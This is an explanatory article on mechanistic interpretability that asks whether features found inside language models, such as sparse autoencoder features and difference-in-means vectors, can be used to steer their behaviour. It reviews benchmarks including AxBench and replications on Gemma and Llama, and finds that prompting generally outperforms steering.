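# Does taking a trained model apart give control over its behaviour?

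## What are a model's parts, and what would control mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations that use millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers choose the operations and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down what the finished network does internally. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work of finding out into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. They count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. It is far from obvious that someone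 who can predict a network's behaviour can also control it.

### From tokens to a prediction

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can be several thousand entries long. Each layer of the network then adds to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

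A layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. The first comes from its attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a "query" at the current position, compares it with a "key" at each position it can draw on, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to mix a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds the result. In the example, a head working at the word "of" might bring over information from "Eiffel Tower". The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, whose entries are the neurons. It then applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones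 unchanged.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole computation as a sum. If h₀ is the vector for the input token, the vector after L layers is

h_L = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L),

leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. One last matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

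Each layer of a transformer computes its contribution to the sum from the total so far, so removing an unwanted early term also changes the later terms. This makes a transformer harder to take apart than its form as a sum suggests.

### Features, circuits and parameter components

Many of a model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are properties that the model represents, usually as directions in the space of activations. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Researchers measure a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. There is no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used the last, a property to which a large enough network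 would reliably devote a neuron, though they conceded that this definition was slightly circular. In practice, researchers often find features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions.

A list of features describes the contents of an activation at one place in the network. It leaves out how earlier layers computed those contents and what later layers do with them. The list may also capture only part of how the model represents a concept. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a researcher may find one direction that makes a model refuse requests or stop refusing them, but the model may still represent refusal in other ways at other layers.

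A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. The standard small example is completing a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after A B C A B. In a two-layer model, one head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. A second head, working at the final B, uses that information to find and retrieve C. Unlike a list of features, a circuit includes the computation. It leaves out everything beyond the chosen behaviour, and usually some of that behaviour too. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

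Parameter components are pieces of the weights themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) builds on earlier work that split a network into sparsely used pieces which add up to its original weights, and that used ablations to find which pieces matter on a given input. In the simplest form each piece belongs to one matrix W and consists of two vectors, as in the notation of *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026):

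W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the pieces fail to cover. A piece reads the activation along v and writes along u: if the reading is 3, it adds 3u to the matrix's output. The attraction is that the pieces belong to the mechanism that runs on every input, where a feature list describes only its products. But a piece comes with no meaning attached, and someone still has to establish what its two directions stand for. Nor does a mechanism have to stay inside one matrix. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that one of the main methods left the grouping of pieces into larger mechanisms to future work.

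### Why a change to one feature reaches others

A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. If a network stores three features there, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up traces of the others. Researchers call this overlapping storage superposition and the traces interference. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks trained on artificial data. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were nearly always active kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere, and the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the occasional error.

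Three features in a plane are enough to show what this does to an intervention. Three vectors of length one, w₁, w₂ and w₃, lie at 120 degrees to each other, so the dot product of each pair is −0.5. The network stores the values f₁, f₂ and f₃ as h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃, and a later layer reads feature *i* by taking the dot product of wᵢ with h and applying a ReLU. If only feature 2 is active, with the value 1.5, its dot product is 1.5 and the other two are −0.75, which the ReLU sets to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that recovery in this arrangement is exact whenever a single feature is active.

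A researcher who wants more of feature 1 adds 2 units along w₁. The reading of feature 1 rises by 2, but each of the other readings falls by 1, because 2 × (−0.5) = −1.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at the start | −0.75 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| After adding 2 units along w₁ | 1.25 | 0.5 | −1.75 |
| After the ReLU | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Feature 2 has lost two thirds of its strength, although the researcher did not target it. Feature 3 has fallen by the same amount, but its reading was already below zero, so the drop has no visible effect.

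Thresholds can also hide a side effect on an active feature, as long as the effect is small. For example, a later neuron might fire whenever the reading of feature 2 is above 1. Adding 0.8 units along w₁ lowers that reading from 1.5 to 1.1. The neuron still fires, so a researcher who checks only the output will report no side effect. The reading keeps falling in proportion to the amount added, and at 1.2 units it reaches 0.9 and the neuron stops firing.

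Subtracting a direction is worse than adding one because it can switch on other features. If no feature is active and we subtract 2w₁ to suppress feature 1, the readings for the other two features rise to 1 each, and the ReLU lets both through. Since the three vectors sum to zero, subtracting 2w₁ produces the same activation as adding 2w₂ and 2w₃, so later layers would process both identically. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlaps between directions as the harmful ones because they switch on absent features, but negative overlaps have the same effect when a direction is subtracted.

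Elhage and colleagues calculated how much interference between features adds to the loss when only one feature is active. Negative interference adds nothing because the ReLU turns negative inputs into zero, and a small negative bias before the ReLU removes small positive interference too. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to separate directions whose interference is already removed. But training fits those biases to the activations that the training data produce, and a vector that a researcher adds by hand may not resemble any of them.

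It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. A space with thousands of dimensions holds a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so any one overlap can be far smaller than 0.5, but there may be many more overlaps. Elhage and colleagues said that it was "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several things are weak evidence for superposition, because they also appear when directions at exact right angles to each other don't line up with the neurons. The example of the plane shows how side effects can arise, but not how large they would be in a deployed model.

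### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers use three basic operations to find out what a part does. Ablation removes the part, or replaces its value with a neutral one such as zero or its average over many inputs. Ablating the direction of an inactive feature can weaken an active one. In the plane, with only feature 2 active, ablating the direction of feature 1 removes the −0.75 that lies along w₁, which lowers the reading of feature 2 from 1.5 to 1.125.

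Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and on the same sentence about the Colosseum, then repeat the first run with one head's output taken from the second. A common measure is the difference between two logits, here "Paris" minus "Rome". If it falls from 4 to 1, the effect of that head's output is 3. Patching tests a contrast, so the result depends on the pair of inputs. This pair can reveal what carries the identity of the landmark, but not what carries the fact that the sentence asks for a city, since both sentences do.

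Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by averaging the activations over examples of a wanted behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of its opposite. They can use steering as an experiment, like ablation and patching, or as a means of control. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect, unlike that of a weight edit, ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

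### Explaining, predicting and manipulating

An imaginary chatbot answers in French whenever the user's message ends in French. A researcher traces how it does so on one message. She finds a head that carries the language of the last sentence to the final position, and an MLP that turns this into higher logits for French words. If she is right, she can explain that reply, but she still can't predict what will happen with a message half in French and half in Spanish, which may involve other heads. She also can't control the behaviour by ablating the head, because another head then does the same job and the reply is still in French.

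A second researcher finds a direction in layer 10 and can predict from the activations along it, almost without error, whether the chatbot will reply in French. When he adds the direction to the activations of an English conversation, the reply doesn't change, because the later layers get the language from somewhere else. He can predict the language, but he doesn't know the mechanism behind it and can't use the direction to change it. A third researcher subtracts the average activation for English replies from the average for French ones and adds the difference to the activations in every run, and the chatbot now answers everybody in French. She has manipulated the model without knowing which components caused the change, and she can't predict what it will do when a user asks for Python code.

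Barez and colleagues warn that a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control. They also warn that successful steering is not a mechanistic explanation, since the added vector may act through several features or an unintended route. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can read it" up to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. They add that meeting one level does not imply meeting the others. An intervention can change behaviour through the claimed pathway, which is the fifth level, without the account predicting the results of new interventions, which is the sixth.

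### Five tests for manipulation

A claim to control a model through its parts should survive five checks.

1. The intended change occurs. The chatbot does answer in French, and does so far more often than it did before.
2. Little else changes. Barez and colleagues score this by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. An effect of 0.6 on the target and 0.1 on each of two controls gives 0.75. The score covers only the controls that somebody thought to include, and hidden thresholds are a reason to repeat it at several strengths.
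3. The output stays coherent. A model that repeats "bonjour" without end has switched to French and become useless.
4. The effect holds on new inputs: paraphrases, other topics, longer conversations, and inputs unlike any from which the researcher built the intervention. Barez and colleagues count brittleness of this kind among the main weaknesses of steering.
5. The method beats prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting means asking for the behaviour in the input text, and fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples. A line that says "answer in French" costs almost nothing, so a method that needs weeks of work on the model's internals ought to do something that this line can't.

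Barez and colleagues list missing baselines and hand-picked examples among the field's common faults, so a published success may have passed only the first check. Researchers can still learn something about the model from a method that fails the comparison with prompting, but the method has then succeeded only as an experiment.

A trained model is one snapshot of a process, although the discussion so far, like most interpretability research, treats it as a finished object. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over a very large number of steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra has argued that anyone who studies only the last checkpoint risks mistaking the function or origin of what they find. Developers can intervene in the finished model, by steering its activations or editing its weights, or in its training,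 by changing the data, the objective or the weights partway through, before the unwanted structure has formed. The five checks apply to both, though a change to training has to work better than simpler changes to training, such as filtering the data. Developers sometimes train a model further after release, which changes its weights, so an explanation of the old checkpoint may no longer describe the model that is running.

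## How are features found, and how well do they steer?

To steer a model with a feature, researchers need the feature's direction, and when features share neurons, they can't read that direction off any single neuron. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to search for directions without a list of concepts to look for. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the medium-sized production model of the AI company Anthropic.

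### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE handles one activation at a time. Templeton and colleagues took theirs from the residual stream halfway through the model. If x is the activation, the encoder computes a strength for every feature *i* in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where training sets the vector aᵢ and the number bᵢ. After training, the ReLU returns zero for nearly all the features, so the list of strengths is a sparse code. The decoder rebuilds the activation from this code by adding up directions:

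x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction that the dictionary holds for feature *i*, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise the average, over a great many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The sparsity term penalises each active feature in proportion to its strength, which favours rebuilding an activation from few features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, without changing the reconstruction.

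Suppose that training on the earlier plane example has found exactly the directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ for both encoder and decoder, with all biases at zero. The activation 1.5w₂ then has the code (0, 1.5, 0), and the decoder returns 1.5w₂ without error. If λ is 0.2, the loss is 0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30. But the code (0, 1.4, 0) has a lower loss, 0.1² + 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.29. The penalty therefore trains the SAE to understate the strength of a feature that it has identified correctly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes a variant that avoids this fault and is used in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The variant leaves readings above a learned threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero, and its penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

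The plane is an easy example because the dictionary matches the features, whereas nobody knows the right dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Up to 35% of the variance may therefore be in the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which no feature accounts for. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% of those in the largest were dead, meaning that they never became active. That left the largest with roughly 12 million live features, though a second SAE trained on the same data might have learned different ones.

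Training numbers these features but doesn't name them. There are millions, too many for people to read through, so researchers have a language model describe each feature from passages that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages, and researchers score the description by how accurate those predictions are. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, grade about 1,000 activations for each of four features, chosen because they were easy to interpret. The highest activations of one feature were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that such labels are based entirely on the text that activates a feature. The labels therefore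 don't establish whether a feature that detects a concept will also make the model produce it.

### From a feature to a control

Clamping means fixing one feature at a chosen value while the model runs. The researcher encodes x, replaces the strength fⱼ with a number α, and decodes the altered code. She then adds back the reconstruction error, since otherwise the later layers would receive the SAE's imperfect copy of everything else in the activation. All the other features cancel out, and what remains is

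x′ = x + (α − fⱼ)dⱼ.

So clamping adds the feature's decoder direction, scaled by the difference between α and the feature's current activation. With α = 10, it adds 10dⱼ where the feature was off and only 2dⱼ where its activation was already 8. The simpler method of adding αdⱼ everywhere gives 10dⱼ in both cases. The formula uses only two things from the SAE, the direction dⱼ and the feature's current activation. That direction can overlap with other features, as w₁ did in the plane.

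There is a much cheaper way to get a direction, the subtraction of averages already described:

v = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent).

This difference in means requires no dictionary, but someone has to name the concept beforehand and supply examples. Researchers have extracted character traits in this way, as "persona vectors". The vector v also contains everything else that differs on average between the two sets. If the texts about coffee are 2 units higher along a coffee direction and also 1 unit higher along a direction for informal writing, adding v makes the model write more informally as well as more about coffee. SAEs need no examples in advance, but a feature's label may be wrong, and the dictionary may not contain the wanted feature at all.

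### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, a few days after Templeton and colleagues published their results, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would recommend spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would write a love story about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate".

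Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor fine-tuned it, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That description fits the activations, since the change ran along one direction, but it fits the behaviour poorly. The model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions, and Anthropic itself warned that the model might act in unexpected and even jarring ways.

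The demonstration showed that a direction researchers had found without labelled examples, in a model Anthropic was selling at the time, could bring its subject into readable answers to a wide range of requests. But this was one feature out of millions, and it worked especially well. The announcement did not report how often the steering worked, what else it damaged, or how it compared with instructing the model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply. Anthropic's October follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), described the earlier steering experiments as qualitative.

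### Lenses, probes and prompts on four models

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measured how often steering succeeded in four language models (GPT2-small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b). They steered the models towards ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco. The 210 prompts were open-ended, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", so that a sensible answer could mention almost any topic. An intervention succeeded if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the 30 tokens the model generated next. Llama3.1-8b rated the coherence of the output, and its ratings correlated well with human ratings.

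The comparison covered SAEs, steering vectors made from differences in means, linear probes, and two "lenses". Linear probes are classifiers that learn from labelled examples to tell whether an activation contains a concept. The logit lens applies the model's last matrix, which produces the logits, to an activation from an earlier layer, so every token in the vocabulary counts as a feature. To steer with it, Bhalla and colleagues raised the score of a token such as "yoga" and used an approximate inverse of the matrix to turn the scores back into an activation. The tuned lens works the same way but adds a learned linear correction.

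The lenses did best among these methods. With coherence still within one point of the unsteered model's average, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed considerably larger changes to the activations for reasonable success. Yet plainly asking the model to talk about the topic beat them all, wherever this was possible. (It was not possible with GPT2-small, which never had training in following instructions.)

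The test suited the lenses because it looked for a particular word, and a lens raises that word's score directly. This also explains why a lens failed at high strength by producing "Yoga Yoga Yoga", while most other methods drifted into repeating unrelated phrases. The SAEs had a handicap that can be avoided when clamping. Bhalla and colleagues passed the edited reconstruction to the model without adding back the error, so even an SAE edit of size zero changed the activation. They mostly blamed the labels for the SAEs' results. One feature labelled as referring to coffee sometimes stood for beans and coffee beans, and raised mentions of coffee only some of the time.

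The lenses' advantage shrank on harder concepts. Bhalla and colleagues tried to make Gemma2-2b and Llama3-8b produce religious speech, gendered language and French. No internal method did well consistently across concepts and models, and the logit lens was unusable for French because a few tokens can't represent a whole language. Prompting generally did best again, by the widest margin on French.

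### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a task closer to what a chatbot has to do. The model had to work a given concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. They used the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, they drew ten instructions and tried 14 steering strengths, using five instructions to choose the strength and the other five to measure the result.

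A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which a single low grade lowers sharply. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. Any grade of 0 makes the whole score 0, so a Golden Gate Claude that writes fluently about the bridge but ignores the question scores 0.

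The table averages the scores over the two layers of each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.715 | 1.074 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.712 | 0.771 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.165 |

LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that train few parameters. LoRA learns a small addition to the weights, and LoReFT learns a small edit to the activations. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which uses labelled examples to learn a single direction for each concept, training it both to detect the concept and to produce it.

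The paper's subtitle, which says that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, needs some qualification, because only one of the simple ways of getting a steering vector, the difference in means, beat the SAEs. Probes and three other methods did worse than SAEs. The difference in means led by only 0.074 on a scale that runs to 2, and it won about 59% of concept-by-concept comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. Both methods are far below prompting, and that gap matters much more for anyone who wants to control a model.

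ReFT-r1 steers by adding one direction at one layer, as an SAE does, but scores more than three times as high. Adding a vector can therefore work tolerably well, and the directions taken from the SAEs were either wrong for the task or wrongly labelled. Wu and colleagues wrote that the poor SAE scores partly reflect the automatic labels, which lean towards individual words and miss more abstract concepts. However, picking features with the help of labelled examples, instead of relying on the published labels, slightly lowered the SAEs' average score, to 0.157.

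The difference in means may also have been at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the examples that contained the concept, and Gemma wrote the ones that didn't. Subtracting the averages would therefore leave some of the difference between the two models' writing styles in the vector.

### The reply from 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen set out to show that this result underrated the SAEs. They kept the AxBench grading and one of its models, Gemma-2-9B, but moved to layers 17 and 32, used sparser SAEs and replaced the labels. Their new labels came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked whether a high share predicted a tag such as "baseball". They discarded rare tags, then features that scored low on a separate test of influence over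 the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each of 11 sites.

Steering with these pairs came close to the LoRA score from AxBench and matched it on several sites. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under the old labels, they got about the same poor result as Wu and colleagues, so the two papers agree about the features that AxBench tested. Jørgensen and Hansen add that a dictionary contains much better features, which can be found with labelled data.

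They also list a separate strength for each feature as a change, saying that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. The AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for every concept, so this is unlikely to explain much of the gain. Removing either the greater sparsity or the test of influence made only a modest difference. The gain seems to come from choosing features by their match with real tags. The selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their old descriptions, so part of the gain doesn't depend on the new labels.

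Whether this answers AxBench depends on what the SAE is for. Wu and colleagues took a concept from the list and tested how well its feature could produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen first searched for features that matched some tag well, then tested how well those features could produce their tags. A researcher who wants to know whether an SAE finds real causes inside a model can reasonably look only at the best matches. But a developer who needs to control a particular behaviour may find that it has no good feature.

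The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which measured it on different and often more awkward concepts. Prompting scored higher on their simpler labels than on AxBench's, and LoRA might have too if they had trained it on them. Prompting stayed ahead of steering throughout. When they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using public SAEs from Llama Scope, they failed to steer the model well. The title's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" may hold for selected concepts on one model, if the baseline is the difference in means.

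In one of their sample outputs, with an "alcohol" feature turned up at layer 17, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. That output scored 1.5. In another, with a "China" feature turned up at layer 32, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got full marks for the concept but scored 0 overall.

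### A replication on Llama 3.1

Ronge and colleagues tested the claims about Claude 3 Sonnet on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, again using the Llama Scope SAEs, which have about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They reproduced the basic result. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. Setting the feature's coefficient to 2 changed the drink to coffee, and setting it to −2 removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts where it was expected. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also steered the output as their labels suggested.

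Other features steered less reliably. Ronge and colleagues used the only tennis feature in layer 16 to steer the model's answer to "My favorite sport is". The model answered baseball without steering, soccer at a coefficient of 1, and tennis only at 2. With a feature for the effects of coffee on health, the model named coffee as its favourite drink at a coefficient of 5 but tea at 6, and at 8 its grammar also began to fail. With a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics", the model gave the American robin as its example of a bird at every strength they tried.

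One feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Two more features, in layers 6 and 19, had identical labels, but all three activated on different text and affected the output differently, so nobody could tell them apart by label alone. More generally, steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output, steering in late layers often had little effect, and steering in middle layers worked best.

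Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked these cases, which therefore don't show what share of features fail. Some cases are weaker evidence than others. The team generated the text with a fixed random seed, and a model that gives several sports similar probabilities may switch from baseball to soccer after almost any disturbance, so the intermediate switch to soccer proves little about tennis. The "coff" feature is better evidence, because the text that activated it and the effect of suppressing it both indicate the same mistake in its label. A few failures are enough for their argument, because a fault that three people can find with public tools is already serious in a method meant to keep a deployed model safe.

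### Strength, coherence and the case against prompting

Every steering method has an adjustable strength, and the useful range can be narrow. In AxBench, raising the strength lowered the instruction-following grade for every method. At the earlier layers, the concept grade rose and then fell, so past some point stronger steering made the output express the concept less. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which attempted a similar demonstration with an Eiffel Tower feature, found that the best strength was about half the size of a layer's typical activation. The useful range around it was so narrow that a strength that worked for one prompt often failed for another. Clamping worked better there than adding, which may be because clamping adds less where the feature is already active, though AxBench did not find this advantage on Gemma. Steering several Eiffel Tower features at once helped only marginally.

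Anthropic's follow-up work tested 29 features and found no significant loss on a broad multiple-choice exam for coefficients between −5 and 5. Ronge and colleagues point out that a model also stays coherent if the feature does nothing. The exam result therefore doesn't show that the steering worked. The appendix to Anthropic's study contains an example in which the text moves from nursing at a factor of 5 to men in early education at 12, and it warns that too high a factor can harm quality and relevance. A feature is usable only in the range of strengths where the concept appears and the answer stays coherent. For Ronge and colleagues' feature about coffee and health, which they tested on one prompt, that range ended somewhere between 5 and 6.

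Prompting has no such dial, but it did best on average in every comparison that included it. In AxBench, its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to almost 1.1 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's score fell slightly and the score for difference in means barely changed. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a developer would expect larger models to follow instructions better, and there is no equally obvious reason to expect them to be easier to steer.

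Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is a slightly unfair comparison, since developers train these models to obey prompts, and they describe steering as a form of controlled damage. The objection is right as a point about science, because a feature that pushes its concept into the output has passed a causal test regardless of how well a prompt would do. But it matters little for control, because developers can use prompts anyway. A better defence of steering is that the benchmarks set tasks on which prompts are strongest, since they asked for a topic and nothing in the conversation pushed the other way. Wu and colleagues worry that users can get around prompts and fine-tuning with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to defeat a model's instructions, but their benchmark measures how well a method inserts a concept when nobody is trying to keep it out.

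## Does a feature that detects a concept also produce it?

Researchers usually choose an SAE feature by the text that activates it and then steer with its decoder direction, dᵢ. But a different vector, aᵢ, determines when the feature activates. The SAE's training loss doesn't depend on what the language model does next, so a feature could detect coffee perfectly and still hardly affect whether the model mentions it.

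### The predict/control discrepancy

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) noted that several groups had found that the best vector for predicting a behaviour was different from the best one for steering it. They called this the predict/control discrepancy. Correlation explains part of it, because a probe learns whatever goes along with the behaviour in its training examples, whether or not the model uses it. Wattenberg and Viégas suggested a further cause, that one activation may hold the same concept in several places.

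Their example is a layer that copies information about the previous token into the current position. If tᵢ is the vector at position *i* before this layer, the vector after it is

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁,

where the matrix A rotates the previous token's vector so that later layers can tell the two apart. If v is the direction for toxic language, a toxic current word appears along v and a toxic previous word along Av. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features, and a good SAE would list them as two separate features.

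Suppose that later layers score the toxicity of the next word as 0.9 times the reading along v plus 0.1 times the reading along Av (these weights are invented). A researcher trains a probe at the last token of each prompt. That token is usually a harmless word such as "and", where the reading along v is close to zero, so the probe learns Av. She then ablates Av at every position. Where a toxic word follows another toxic word, both readings are 1, so ablating Av lowers the score from 1 to 0.9. Ablating v instead would have lowered it to 0.1.

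Wattenberg and Viégas described their analysis as speculative, and real models may not store concepts this way. Still, the probe in the example works correctly. It detects a real representation of toxicity, which the model uses, though not very much.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, score each SAE feature separately for detecting and producing a concept. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction most directly promotes, which they find with the logit lens. For the input score, which measures detection, they take 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the token in each sentence where the activation is strongest. The score is the fraction of these tokens that are among the 20.

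For the output score, they run the model on the words "In my experience," and turn the feature up by ten times the strength of the most active feature. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

(1 − r/|V|) × p,

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this quantity minus its value without steering. Because the vocabulary is so large, the first factor is almost 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that steering adds to the best token on the list.

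One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues turned it up strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature whose list consists of forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess.

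These two are fairly typical of their layers. In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, those in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in between both scores were low. A few features scored high on both but steered oddly. One for "contact", for example, made the model write about "lenses". This pattern seems to conflict with Ronge and colleagues' finding that late layers often steered poorly, but they had chosen many of their features by labels based on activating text, which in late layers is a poor guide to what a feature produces.

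Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores and repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B. With a threshold of 0.1, the SAEs scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement over the scores Wu and colleagues had reported for these layers, 0.191 and 0.140. However, when Arad and colleagues reran the test without the filter, the SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They attribute the gap between their unfiltered scores and those of Wu and colleagues to a different sample of instructions or an unstable language-model grader.

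The filter also removes the concepts whose features fail, whereas the scores they quote for the rival methods are averages over all the concepts, so the comparison has the same weakness as Jørgensen and Hansen's. Even so, prompting still scores far higher. The output score takes only one run of the model per feature to compute, and it is good at ruling features out.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features that correlate best with a behaviour was consistently suboptimal for steering, across several methods and tasks. Features whose directions resembled that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that an SAE may split one behaviour among several features.

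### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

An SAE with clearer features might be better for steering overall, even if individual features steer poorly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs, 30 on each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five designs at six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well the features' descriptions predict activations, and measured steering with AxBench.

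Kendall's τ between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298. τ is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared among those with many active features, though each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs.

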